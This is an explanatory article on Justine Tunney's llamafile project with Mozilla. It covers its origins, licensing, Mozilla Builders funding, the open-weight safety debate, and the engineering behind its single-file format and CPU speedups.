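# Justine Tunney, llamafile and Mozilla's push for local AI

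## How Justine Tunney came to build llamafile with Mozilla

Llamafile is an open-source project that packs a large language model and the software that runs it into a single file that a user can download and start on an ordinary computer. Each file made with the project's tools is also called a llamafile. The programmer Justine Tunney built it with Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and they released the first version at the end of November 2023. Mozilla wanted AI that people could run without depending on a handful of companies. Tunney came to the project from working on how to compile a program once and run it on any operating system.

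### What it took to run a model in 2023

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a blog post that April, Tunney (2023) called them "just a bunch of floating point numbers on disk". A separate program has to load them into memory and perform inference, the arithmetic that turns a prompt into an answer. Hackaday (2023) said language models were harder to share than other software because the weights and the program were separate.

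Users of ChatGPT never see any of this, because OpenAI keeps the weights and runs inference in the cloud. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer hasn't published the training data and code. Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, set off a wave of such models, although Meta at first made people request access. Many people call these models "open source". In *llamafile*, the essay presenting the project for Mozilla, Stephen Hood acknowledged that the label was in dispute.

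Running a model was harder than getting its weights. According to Hood, a newcomer might have to copy code from GitHub, install many Python packages, find the right version of Nvidia's developer kit and compile C++ code, following instructions that could go out of date overnight. Hood had a project to promote, but others described similar problems. According to *Free the AIs*, an article on the hardware site Hackster, anyone who installed a second model would probably break the first. File formats also kept changing. At the end of March 2023 llama.cpp, a popular inference program, switched to a new format, and people with older weights had to convert them with a script Tunney had written.

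A llamafile combines the weights of one model, a copy of llama.cpp to do the inference, and Tunney's C library, Cosmopolitan, so users don't have to assemble the parts themselves. Cosmopolitan lets the same compiled program run on Windows, macOS, Linux, FreeBSD, OpenBSD and NetBSD. When the project launched, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison described how to use it in *llamafile is the new best way to run an LLM* (Willison, 2023). He downloaded a file of about 4 GB containing LLaVA 1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. He used one command to make the file executable and a second to start it, and the chat window opened in a web browser. After the download, the model ran without an internet connection.

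Windows will not run an executable larger than 4 GB, so llamafile could not always package a model as a single file there. Hackaday reported that only LLaVA, of the three sample models at launch, was under the limit, and Mozilla's instructions for the project put the margin at 30 MB. Windows users who wanted a bigger model had to download the llamafile program by itself, which was a few megabytes, and keep the weights in a second file. That works well enough, but it gives up the single-file format that made the project distinctive.

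### Tunney's earlier work

At Google, Tunney worked on the Bazel build system, the company's TensorFlow machine-learning framework and Nomulus, a platform for running internet domain registries. She was also a technical lead on TensorBoard, which charts the progress of TensorFlow training runs, according to *Justine Tunney*, a biography from AI Engineer, the organisers of a conference where she later spoke.

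Tunney's interest in open source went beyond her own code. In 2016 she used BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, to find about 2,600 GitHub projects that depended on a Java library with a security hole, and organised roughly 50 colleagues to help send in fixes. In *Operation Rosehub*, Tunney (2017) argued that repair on this scale works best when the software is open, because outsiders can then find and patch the fault.

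Tunney left Google in 2018 to focus on independent open-source work, above all on the Cosmopolitan library. Programmers normally have to compile a C program separately for each operating system, because Windows, macOS and Linux expect different file formats and offer different system functions. A program compiled with Cosmopolitan runs on all of them unchanged. To show what the library could do, Tunney and the other Cosmopolitan developers wrote redbean, a single-file web server that can contain an entire web application. Redbean is llamafile's closest predecessor, and llamafile uses much of the same idea, with a model's weights in the file instead of web pages.

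The other half came from llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 so that people could run LLaMA on their own machines. Tunney was volunteering on the project within weeks, and she set out to fix its slow starts. Each time the program ran, it read gigabytes of weights from disk and copied them into memory. An operating system function called mmap() avoids this copying by making a file on disk appear directly in memory. A first attempt, which kept the existing structure of the code, improved loading time by 18%. Tunney then wrote a throwaway hack, which she called "an abomination", to prove that loading could be close to instant if the weights were laid out on disk exactly as the program needed them in memory. By her figures, the finished version loaded LLaMA 100 times faster and used half as much memory.

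In the same post, Tunney credited a developer known as Slaren with writing the first mmap() code that the project adopted, which covered the smallest LLaMA model, and another volunteer, oKatanaaa, with doing the most to make the method work on Windows. Tunney herself contributed the new file format, which extended the method to the larger models. Their weights had come in several pieces (eight for the largest), and her conversion tool combined each model's pieces into a single file, about eight months before llamafile.

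### The route into Mozilla

Mozilla first funded Tunney for work on Cosmopolitan. The money came from the Mozilla Internet Ecosystem program (MIECO), which supported individual technologists whose projects Mozilla thought were good for the internet. Applicants had to name a specific challenge and show one to two years of steady work on the subject, and Mozilla accepted existing projects. Mozilla's *MIECO 2023* describes Tunney's assignment as extending universal binary files from x86 chips to ARM chips. x86 chips, from Intel and AMD, run most PCs, while ARM chips run phones, the Raspberry Pi and Apple's newer Macs.

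That work came out on 31 October 2023 as Cosmopolitan 3.0. Tunney (2023), in *Cosmopolitan Third Edition*, announced native ARM support on the Mac and thanked Mozilla for its sponsorship, along with her GitHub sponsors, Patreon subscribers and contributors from the project's Discord community. Without ARM support, llamafiles could not have run natively on recent Macs, including the one on which Willison first tried llamafile.

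According to Hood, the idea of combining Cosmopolitan with llama.cpp came from Mozilla. Its innovation group wanted an open model to be as easy to start as any other app, and chose these two projects after looking for existing software to build on. Tunney had worked on both and was already working with Mozilla through MIECO. In a later, undated statement, she also said that Mozilla recruited her for the job. Hood said the launch came a month after the decision to team up. Willison described llamafile as just released in a post of 29 November 2023, so the decision must have come at about the time Cosmopolitan 3.0 was released.

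A month was enough to build llamafile only because its two main parts already existed, and some hard work still remained. For example, Hood and Tunney wrote in *Introducing llamafile* that Cosmopolitan had no support for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run models fastest, so Tunney had to add it.

### Licences, roles and money

Llamafile was first released under the Apache 2.0 licence, with its changes to llama.cpp under MIT, the licence Gerganov's project already used. Both licences let anyone use, alter and sell the code, though Apache 2.0 adds some conditions, such as requiring people who distribute a changed version to note the changes. Hood and Tunney explained in their announcement that using llama.cpp's own licence for the changes would make it easy for that project to adopt them.

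At first Mozilla used the arrangement as intended. In Mozilla's *Llamafile's progress, four months in*, from April 2024, Hood reported that the team had offered llama.cpp a large set of speed improvements as soon as Tunney finished them. But Tunney (2026) recalled that Iwan Kawrakow, who devised widely used formats for quantization (storing weights with fewer bits each), later sent llamafile an "avalanche" of contributions under Apache 2.0 so that Gerganov could not use them. Apache 2.0 does not forbid reuse, but a project that accepted the code would have to keep Apache's conditions on it and could no longer offer everything under MIT terms.

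Hood, who had previously managed the bookmarking site del.icio.us, led the project for Mozilla, and Tunney was its main programmer. *Llamafile*, the notice for their joint talk at a 2024 conference, lists Hood as project leader and Tunney as lead developer. In its April 2024 update, Mozilla called Tunney "lead developer and project visionary". Others contributed code, including the volunteers ahgamut and mrdomino, who helped with GPU support. Still, Hood's (2025) plans for the project's future included moving on from having "a single primary maintainer".

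Tunney's formal status at Mozilla is less clear. The launch announcement introduced her as "of the Mozilla Internet Ecosystem (MIECO)", and the conference organisers listed Mozilla as her affiliation, but *Justine Tunney*, a profile on the Mozilla Builders website, describes her as an independent developer. All three descriptions could fit a contractor, which is roughly how Tunney has described her role. She says Mozilla first let her attend a weekly meeting and later took her on as a "TVC" (a temporary, vendor or contract worker) in Mozilla Builders, a program that sponsored and co-developed open-source AI projects. Her account is the only public description of the terms.

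No public record shows how much Mozilla paid Tunney, or whether it paid by the hour, by the release or through something closer to a grant. Mozilla's MIECO pages contain no sums, Tunney's note on the funding of Cosmopolitan 3.0 lists the backers without figures, and Hood's 2025 slides mention only "variable funding and flexible terms" for Builders collaborations in general.

### First reactions

Willison called llamafile "now the single best way to get started" with running a language model at home. On an M2 Mac, he got about 55 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second from LLaVA and 24 from a larger Llama 2 model. He most liked that someone could put the file on a USB stick, leave it in a drawer and still have a working model years later, an image that Hood borrowed for Mozilla's own essay.

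Willison had also taken part in MIECO, so he was not a complete outsider, but his praise does not seem to have been a favour. His post gave every command, so readers could check the result. He had called Cosmopolitan's executables "wildly clever" in July 2022, well before llamafile's launch, and Willison (2024), in *llamafile v0.8.13 (and whisperfile)*, was still trying out new releases the summer after it. Hackaday's notice of 2 December 2023 carries less weight as an independent opinion, because its central judgement, that llamafile made models "dramatically easier" to distribute and run, repeats the wording of Mozilla's announcement.

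In *Portable LLMs with llamafile*, a comment thread on the Linux news site LWN, snajpa (2024) dismissed llamafile as llama.cpp under another name and preferred Ollama, a rival program that also includes llama.cpp but makes it easier for beginners to use. daroc (2024), the LWN editor whose article had started the discussion, disagreed in the same thread, pointing out that llamafile wraps llama.cpp in a body of its own code, under a different licence, and sends patches back. daroc was right about the code, but the practical complaint is harder to dismiss, because someone who wants to switch among many models on one computer gains little from having a copy of the program inside each of them. The single file is more useful for giving a model to someone else, or for keeping one.

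By April 2024, llamafile was one of Mozilla's three most-favorited repositories on GitHub. Favoriting a repository takes one click, so the ranking shows developers' interest but is weak evidence of how many ran the software. Adoption by other projects is somewhat better evidence. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had added official support that let users search specifically for llamafiles, and Open Interpreter, an independent open-source AI project, had integrated llamafile. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building AI applications, had also added support, but Kate Silverstein, who worked at Mozilla, wrote the code for both.

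## Why Mozilla backed local AI, and what its Builders program funded

Mozilla wanted llamafile to do more than save developers some trouble. In the launch essay, Hood argued that a handful of technology companies would dominate AI by default, and that people needed a "plan B". The argument has four premises:

1. Most people who use language models reach them through commercial cloud services such as ChatGPT, and many startups build their products on the same few companies' systems.
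2. Users of these services can't check who sees their conversations, what happens to their data or who decides which questions a model will refuse. They have to trust the company.
3. Open source offers an alternative, because people who can fully inspect a technology can understand it, change it and control it.
4. Running a model on one's own computer adds privacy and permanence. The model works offline, nobody else can read the questions or answers, and nobody can alter its behaviour without the user's knowledge.

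Hood concluded that local AI, Mozilla's term for AI that runs on the user's own device, would help open source become "a meaningful counter to centralized, corporate control of AI".

In February 2025, Hood told the audience at FOSDEM, a yearly conference of open-source developers in Brussels, that AI gave Mozilla a sense of déjà vu. Microsoft had once come very close to making the web a feature of Windows, Hood said, and open source was a big reason it failed. Mozilla returned to the comparison in its January 2026 essay *Owners, not renters*, writing that Firefox brought the market share of Microsoft's Internet Explorer down to 55% within a few years.

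The browser comparison is a good reason to take concentration seriously, but a weaker reason to expect the same remedy to work. Anyone with a browser's source code can compile the whole browser. Volunteers wrote llama.cpp in a similar way, but to run a model that Meta had already trained, and training needs computing power that volunteers don't have. The browser market also became concentrated again when Google's Chrome, itself built largely on open-source code, took over the dominant position that Internet Explorer had lost.

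### How well the premises hold up

Hood's description of a market limited to a few cloud services fits developers less well now than it did in 2023. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in July and updated in September, and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. These figures don't cover the general public, though, and developers who use open-weight models through OpenRouter still send their prompts to somebody else's servers.

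The premise about trust is still sound, but local AI may not be the only answer to it. In *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Ziade (2025) called local AI "the gold standard for privacy" but also described a possible middle way. Some Nvidia chips can protect data while a model on a server processes it, often reducing performance by less than 5%. According to Ziade, the obstacle is that the interface most AI services use has no standard way to request this protection.

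Hood's claim about inspection is the weakest of the four. A programmer who dislikes how llama.cpp behaves can find the responsible lines in its source code and edit them. A model's weights have no such lines, and no one can tell from reading the numbers why the model refuses a question or gets a date wrong. Developers can change a model by training it further, but this shapes its behavior less directly than editing a program does.

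The training data and code would reveal more, but few developers publish them in full. In August 2026 Mozilla compared 16 notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, and none included the information about training data that the definition requires. Hood had claimed only that such models were "generally more open and transparent" than commercial ones, which is fair, but that is well short of allowing full inspection. Mozilla's Mark Surman was later more careful, describing openness as a gradient instead of a yes-or-no question in *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, which Mozilla published in August 2026.

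The case for running models locally is much stronger, because users can test it themselves by turning off the Wi-Fi. The inference program is also open source in the ordinary sense, so outsiders can check whether it sends data anywhere. But running a model locally doesn't give users control over how its developer trained it. The developer chose the data and trained the model to refuse certain requests, and every downloaded copy behaves accordingly. Because nobody can alter a downloaded copy remotely, its mistakes remain too.

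Users of local AI also depend on large companies for new models. Meta's LLaMA started the wave that Hood welcomed, and much of the current supply comes from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chinese companies built seven of those eight OpenRouter favourites. If these companies stopped releasing weights, people could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would slowly fall behind. There are exceptions, such as the national model that a public consortium in Switzerland trained on public supercomputers, releasing its weights, data and training code.

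Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, but the leading open models are far too big to run on a laptop. On an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, the best model that runs on a single GPU scored 23 points below the overall leader, while the best that runs on one server scored 10 points below. So most of the evidence that open models are catching up comes from models that an ordinary llamafile user can't run.

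### The safety objection and Mozilla's reply

Hood promised that no one could ever take a local model away from its user. Critics of open-weight releases see that permanence as a danger. A company that runs its model in the cloud can filter requests, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that people have downloaded. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, warns that others can retrain a released model to get around its built-in safeguards, and that existing regulation and safeguards cannot contain the resulting risks.

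Mozilla had published a reply, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, in October 2023, a month before llamafile came out. It eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. Surman and Mitchell Baker signed for Mozilla, alongside the security expert Bruce Schneier, the AI researcher Deborah Raji and Yann LeCun of Meta. The signatories accepted that people could abuse openly available models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power, and wanted independent researchers and regulators to be able to study AI systems.

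This is a good answer to anyone who thinks closed models are safe, but it doesn't deal well with the point about recall. Scrutiny makes ordinary software safer because people find faults, developers fix them and users install the fixes. Tunney's 2016 patching campaign worked this way. Researchers may well find faults in released weights too, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install the corrected version.

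The main official assessments since then support the critics on this point. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A short lag matters because a dangerous ability that first appears behind a company's controls could soon be available without them. According to a summary by the policy institute IISD, the full 2026 report found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. But the November update also gives Mozilla's side some support, because it found that safeguards can fail even when they are kept in place. In tests, skilled attackers who had ten attempts could still get past them about half the time.

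In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come close to the best American systems, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of such models. In response, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opens with a comparison to the open-source pioneers of the 1980s. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, summarised the letter as arguing that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security, so governments should deal with real risks through targeted measures. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

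Some signatories had an obvious interest, especially Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models. OpenAI and Google were more surprising signatories, because both make much of their AI revenue from closed models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Yet in *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied ever advocating a ban and called open-weight models "a public good" if they lack dangerous capabilities, and most of the remaining disagreement is about that condition.

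Surman's essay the following month was a better reply than the 2023 statement. Surman argued that a model's risk depends on the whole system around it, including its safeguards, its moderation and the setting in which people use it. That argument works well for a hospital or company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but least well for local AI, where the user controls all of those things and can switch them off. The danger from local AI is limited today mostly because models small enough for a home computer are well behind the strongest ones. If the very small models with "powerful capabilities" hoped for in Hood's essay arrive, this reassurance will weaken.

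### What Builders paid for

Mozilla Builders funded projects based on this argument. At FOSDEM, Hood compared OpenAI to a bullet train and open-source developers to drivers stuck in traffic. OpenAI offered one clean interface, while anyone building with open models had to choose a model, a program to run it, a database and often several other tools. Mozilla therefore looked for projects in seven areas where it thought open source was lagging. It made local AI the theme for 2024 because it expected such projects to be hard for big platforms to capture. Mozilla's 2026 survey gives this diagnosis some support, since it found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributed the gap to poor tooling, though it is not a neutral judge of the cause.

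Mozilla provided some of the support through one-to-one collaborations, which it arranged case by case with independent developers or academic teams, without an application process. Llamafile was the first. In June 2024, Mozilla announced the next, independent developer Alex Garcia's sqlite-vec, in *Sponsoring sqlite-vec to enable more powerful Local AI applications*.

Sqlite-vec adds vector search to SQLite, a small database built into many programs, including Firefox. An AI model first converts each passage of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the user asks a question, the program converts the question too, finds the passages with the closest vectors and gives them to a language model along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer from documents it never saw in training,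 such as the user's own notes. Few vector databases at the time were designed to run on a user's device, so without sqlite-vec, a developer who ran a model locally with llamafile might still have had to send those notes to a server.

Mozilla also ran a 12-week accelerator for developers. Applications opened in June 2024 and closed on 1 August, and work began on 12 September. After the closing demo day in San Francisco on 5 December, Mozilla reported that nearly 200 applicants from more than 40 countries had competed for 14 places. Each project could receive up to $100,000, and Mozilla took no ownership stake in return, according to its *Community at our Core*. The grants therefore totaled at most $1.4 million, a very small sum for a program meant to help open source compete with OpenAI and Google.

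One of the 14, the European team Pleias, worked on the problem of closed training data, which makes Hood's claim about inspection so weak. It released Common Corpus, a dataset of more than two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, much of it in languages other than English. At demo day it announced three language models trained entirely on open data, the largest with about three billion parameters. Outsiders can examine what these models were trained on, which they can't do with Meta's. Hood drew the same contrast at FOSDEM, calling the Pleias approach "actually open source", unlike open source as Meta defines it.

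Theia, another of the funded projects, is an open-source code editor. During the accelerator, its developers launched the first version of an AI assistant for programmers. Users can choose which model the assistant uses and edit the instructions it sends to that model. The developers connected it to llamafile, so a programmer could get suggestions from Starcoder2, a code-writing model, without sending any code to a cloud service. According to Mozilla's *Meet the Inaugural Builders Accelerator Cohort*, Theia also works with cloud models, as does Latent Scope, a data-visualisation tool in the same group. Mozilla evidently wanted projects that made local AI possible but didn't insist that they exclude cloud models.

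It is hard to say how much the accelerator achieved. Hood (2025) gave results for three of the projects in the slides for the FOSDEM talk, and they are mostly product launches and signs of interest. Transformer Lab, an application for training and running models without writing code, gained 43% more GitHub stars and doubled its Discord membership, but neither figure measures how many people used it.

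For 2025 Hood announced a new theme, "the next user agent". A user agent is software that acts for a person on the web, usually a browser. Hood reasoned that for 75 years people had built computers around the fact that the machines couldn't understand them, that this had now changed "to some definition of the word understand", and that browsers would change as a result. Mozilla didn't want to leave that change to large for-profit companies. The new theme again covered seven areas, but only one mentioned local AI, under the label "local/hybrid intelligence".

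### Why Firefox offered cloud chatbots first

After the talk, an audience member asked why people could not use Mozilla's own llamafile first in Firefox's experimental AI chatbot sidebar. The questioner had found only proprietary cloud services offered there. Changing Firefox's advanced settings had made it possible to connect a local model, but it still hadn't worked.

"You can," Hood replied, and suggested the trouble might have been a bug in Nightly, the test version of Firefox. Users had to turn on a developer setting to make their own computer appear as an option, and then llamafile or llama.cpp should work. Hood added that Mozilla definitely intended people to be able to use local models, and said, "I do all the time." Hood's reply didn't explain why Mozilla had put the cloud services in the menu and the local option behind a developer setting.

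Part of the explanation may be technical. According to a September 2024 reply in Mozilla's feedback thread, *Share your feedback on the AI services experiment in Nightly*, the sidebar just displayed a web page. ChatGPT already has a web page, but a local model appears in the sidebar only if the user has downloaded it, started it and given it a chat page. Llamafile provides a chat page, so Mozilla could have offered it with some extra work. When the experiment began, Mozilla said it was looking into an easy way to set up a fully local chatbot.

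Firefox runs smaller models locally by default. Firefox 130 introduced a model that describes images in PDF files. It takes up less than 200 MB and runs in a couple of seconds on a laptop. Firefox 141 added another that suggests which tabs belong together. But Ziade, who worked on these features, wrote in December 2025 that models that can handle complex conversations and broad knowledge "still need server-side compute".

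Mozilla's newer AI features follow that division. In September 2026 the sidebar offered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat, according to Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*. Smart Window, a separate browsing mode with a built-in assistant, was then in beta. When OMG! Ubuntu (2026) tried it in March, the choices were a closed Google model and two open-weight ones, from Alibaba and OpenAI. The Alibaba model has 235 billion parameters, far too many for a normal home computer to hold. In September Mozilla added Mistral Small 4 as an open-source alternative to Big Tech's defaults. Users can choose among models from different developers, but by default their prompts still go to a server.

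People who want to keep their prompts on their own computer can connect Firefox's Smart Window to a model running there. Mozilla's help page *Custom Models in Smart Window* explains how to do this with two local programs, Ollama and Lemonade Server, and warns that the assistant may not work as expected. The user has to install the program, download a model and enter the model's name and address in Firefox's settings. Llamafile's server uses the same kind of interface and should work too, but Mozilla's instructions don't mention it.

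## The 2024 AI Engineer World's Fair talk and its claims

In June 2024 Hood and Tunney presented llamafile at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a San Francisco conference for programmers who build software with AI models. Tunney spoke for seven and a half of the talk's 17 minutes. AI Engineer's biography of her lists no other talk. The recording is on Mozilla's website under the title *The Holy Grail of Local AI*.

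Hood argued against control by a few companies, much as in the launch essay, and added an argument about hardware. GPUs are hard to obtain, power-hungry and so expensive that some people can't afford to run a free model that needs one. Hood doubted that it was "a universally good thing" to depend so heavily on them when there was already "an entire planet of CPUs" in ordinary computers.

Tunney spent almost all of her talk on engineering. She did not mention the browser wars or the power of big technology companies, and she praised Nvidia for its hardware and programming tools. She made one argument for openness, while explaining how llamafile uses GPUs.

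### How one file runs on six systems

Every Windows program begins with the letters MZ, which mark a format that goes back to MS-DOS. A stub follows, a tiny DOS program that usually just prints a message that the file can't run in DOS. Windows skips the stub by reading a number at a fixed position near the start of the file, which gives the location of the real program. So a programmer can put almost anything in the stub, and Tunney put in a shell script, a list of commands for Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS.

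A modern shell script normally begins with `#!`, and no file can begin with both `#!` and MZ. Tunney got round this with a convention from Sixth Edition Unix, released in 1975, before `#!` existed. If the system doesn't recognise a file as a program, the shell tries to run it as a script. A file built with Cosmopolitan opens with `MZqFpD='`. Windows accepts the file because its first two letters are MZ. A Unix shell reads the same characters as an instruction to store text in a variable named MZqFpD, and treats the binary data after the quotation mark as part of that text. A second quotation mark ends the text, and the real commands follow.

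Those commands check which system and chip the computer has, then start the matching program from further inside the file. The weights are in a ZIP archive at the end. ZIP files have their table of contents last, so the archive still works with a program in front of it. In *Justine Tunney's Web Page*, Tunney calls the format a "pe+elf+macho+sh+zip polyglot", meaning a single file that works as a Windows, Linux or Mac program, a shell script and a ZIP archive.

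Hood told the audience that they could download a llamafile and "run it on any computer in the world". Tunney's claim that it runs on six operating systems was more accurate. The file contains code only for 64-bit x86 and ARM chips, and Windows still can't run one larger than 4 GB.

### Replacing Nvidia's library

GPUs brought a new packaging problem. A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, and programmers usually use a BLAS library, a set of standard routines, for this arithmetic. Nvidia's version, cuBLAS, is closed source. According to Tunney, many projects had to include 500 MB of it with their own code. She questioned whether a program can still be called "open source" when it spends most of its running time in "a proprietary blob".

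This test is stricter than reading the licence. A program with an open-source licence can still pass nearly all of its work to closed code, so that users can study and change only the part that matters least to its speed. Hood had made the same objection in Mozilla's April update.

Tunney's answer was tinyBLAS, a small open-source replacement. On Windows, llamafile included a prebuilt copy that needed only the graphics driver, so users did not have to install Nvidia's developer kit. Mozilla's *Releases* records a later version that did the same for AMD cards. Hood thought poor software had held those cards back in machine learning.

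TinyBLAS, a small library, at first gave slightly different answers from cuBLAS, which Nvidia has tuned for years. Computers round the result of each addition, and the errors build up over thousands of additions. Llamafile 0.7 introduced Kahan summation, which tracks what each rounding lost and corrects the next addition. According to the release notes, this made the results consistent with those of cuBLAS. The developers claimed only that the new version reduced the need for Nvidia's and AMD's developer kits.

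tinyBLAS moved the arithmetic, which takes up most of the program's running time, into code that anyone can read and change. It is still not a complete solution by Tunney's own standard, because much of Nvidia's driver is closed.

### Unrolling the outer loops

Most of Tunney's part of the talk was about making CPUs faster, mainly at prompt processing. The model reads many tokens together at this stage, so the program can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for all of them. During token generation, the model writes one token at a time, and the program has to fetch the weights again for each. Prompt processing speed therefore depends more on how fast the chip can multiply.

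To multiply matrix A by matrix B, a program pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the paired numbers and adds up the results. In its simplest form, this takes three loops, one inside another:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
  for (j = 0; j < n; j++)
    for (k = 0; k < n; k++)
      C[i][j] += A[i][k] * B[k][j];
```

Every multiplication here needs two numbers from memory. Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication* explains that the innermost loop reads A in order but jumps ahead n elements at each step through B, which is slower. Rearranging B beforehand removes the jumps, but the program still loads the same numbers repeatedly.

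Unrolling a loop means writing out several of its steps so that the program does them in one pass. If a programmer unrolls the innermost loop, the program spends less time on counting but still loads two numbers for each multiplication. Tunney called this a bad idea, since computers can generally do it on their own. She unrolled the outer loops instead. A simplified version takes two rows and two columns at a time (assuming n is even):

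```
for (i = 0; i < n; i += 2)
  for (j = 0; j < n; j += 2) {
    c00 = c01 = c10 = c11 = 0;
    for (k = 0; k < n; k++) {
      a0 = A[i][k];   a1 = A[i+1][k];
      b0 = B[k][j];   b1 = B[k][j+1];
      c00 += a0*b0;   c01 += a0*b1;
      c10 += a1*b0;   c11 += a1*b1;
    }
    C[i][j]   = c00;  C[i][j+1]   = c01;
    C[i+1][j] = c10;  C[i+1][j+1] = c11;
  }
```

Each pass through the inner loop now loads four numbers and does four multiplications, so the program needs one load per multiplication instead of two. With blocks of four rows and four columns, it would need only one load for every two multiplications. The running totals are also independent of one another, so the processor can work on several at once.

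The size of the blocks is limited because the running totals have to fit in the processor's registers, the few places where it holds numbers it is working on. Chips with AVX-512, instructions that can handle sixteen 32-bit numbers at a time, have more and larger registers, and Tunney's code uses them.

BLAS libraries had worked in blocks for decades before Tunney introduced this as "a very simple trick we figured out". Her contribution was 84 fast routines, or kernels, for the number formats and matrix shapes that llama.cpp uses. Hasnain (2024), in *LLaMA Now Goes Faster on CPUs*, quoted her account of writing them in C++ instead of assembly, the processor's own instruction language. She set up her editor so that one button showed her the resulting machine instructions within milliseconds.

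### What the speed figures measured

Hood told the audience that llamafile was between 30% and 500% faster, depending on the CPU, the model and the weights. The range came from Tunney's post about the new kernels. According to Best of AI's *LLaMA Now Goes Faster on CPUs* (2024), a summary of that post, it applied to weights in two formats, F16 and Q8_0, which take about 16 and 8 bits per weight. Tunney gave more detail in llama.cpp's *ggml : add llamafile sgemm*, the note that accompanied the kernels when she contributed them to that project. The figures have different baselines, and all of them are for reading input:

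| Figure | Compared with | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–500% faster | llama.cpp, March 2024 | CPU, mostly F16 and Q8_0 weights | Best of AI |
| 10 times faster | Previous llamafile release | Chips with AVX-512, such as AMD's Zen 4 | llamafile |
| 8 times faster | Previous llamafile release | Raspberry Pi 5, F16 weights | llamafile |
| 4 times faster | llama.cpp before the change | Intel Core i9-14900K, Mistral 7B in F16, 215-token prompt | llama.cpp |
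| 2 times faster | MKL, Intel's own maths library | Matrices small enough for the chip's L2 cache, prompts under 1,000 tokens | Best of AI |

The tenfold figure is the easiest to misread. Mozilla had promoted it in April without naming a chip, and some of the gain probably came from AVX-512 instructions, which llamafile had not supported before version 0.7.

In the talk, Tunney mentioned a fourfold improvement on Alder Lake, a family of Intel chips, just after bringing up token generation. What she said about token generation is unclear. One transcript has "Token generation rates I wanna believe", while an automatic one, Hood and Tunney's *aief 2024 keynote day1 llamafile* (2024), has "Token generation, race I wouldn't believe". Her figure most likely came from the Intel test in the table, where the speed rose from 13 to 52 tokens a second. That test measured prompt processing. The i9-14900K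 is also a later chip than Alder Lake, though it has the same mix of fast and slow cores and Tunney's note treats it as one. (The same note calls the gain fivefold, but 13 to 52 is fourfold.)

Smaller formats gained less at first. Tunney expected an improvement of about 40% for Q4_0, which takes between four and five bits per weight. With the new kernels, F16 could even read input faster than Q4_0, although quantization still saved memory. On her computer, an F16 version of LLaVA went from reading an image at 188 tokens a second to 464, while the 4-bit version read it at 305.

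The 30–500% range was also partly out of date when Hood gave it in June. Mozilla had let Tunney relicense the kernels under MIT so that llama.cpp could use them, and on 22 April Tunney (2024) contributed an improved version that turned them on by default. *July 2024* (2024), a set of benchmarks for a faster variant of llama.cpp, found standard llama.cpp at most 25% slower than the variant with F16, Q8_0 and Q4_0 weights, and credited Tunney's code, also called tinyBLAS. Anyone comparing llamafile with an up-to-date llama.cpp in June would therefore probably have seen a much smaller speedup than Hood's upper figure in those formats.

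Llamafile kept a clearer lead with K-quants, Kawrakow's quantization formats. In the talk, Tunney credited Kawrakow with making them two to four times faster on x86 and ARM chips. A month earlier, Larabel (2024) quoted her in *Llamafile 0.8.5 Delivers Greater Performance* as claiming that K-quants ran consistently twice as fast in llamafile as in llama.cpp.

### Programming a CPU like a GPU

Tunney took her other main technique from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. A model's calculation is a long series of steps, and most steps need the result of the one before. Llamafile divides each step among several threads, which run on different CPU cores, so all of them have to finish before any can safely continue. If threads sleep while they wait, the operating system has to wake them, which can take longer than the step itself.

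CUDA programmers mark such a meeting point with a function called `__syncthreads()`. Tunney showed that a CPU version takes about ten lines of code. A typical version works like this:

1. Each thread finishes its share of the work and adds one to a shared counter.
2. Threads that arrive early stay awake and keep checking a second shared number.
3. The last thread to arrive resets the counter and changes the second number.
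4. The waiting threads see the change, and all of them start the next step.

Because every thread waits for the slowest, this method suits chips whose cores are equally fast. Recent Intel desktop chips combine fast cores with slower "efficiency" cores. Tunney's contribution to llama.cpp therefore left the slow cores out of the default thread count, at first only on Linux, and she gave this as one reason for the fourfold gain on the i9-14900K.

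Tunney's slide gave the benefit of the threading method as 50%, without naming a model or a chip. The notes for llamafile 0.8.2, from the month before the talk, describe text generation as only "slightly faster" because of the kernels and the threading together, mostly on CPUs with many cores running small models. That makes sense, because a small model's steps are short, so waiting takes up more of the total time. Later that month, Tunney reported that very small models ran twice as fast on Threadripper, AMD's line of workstation chips, at both processing prompts and generating text.

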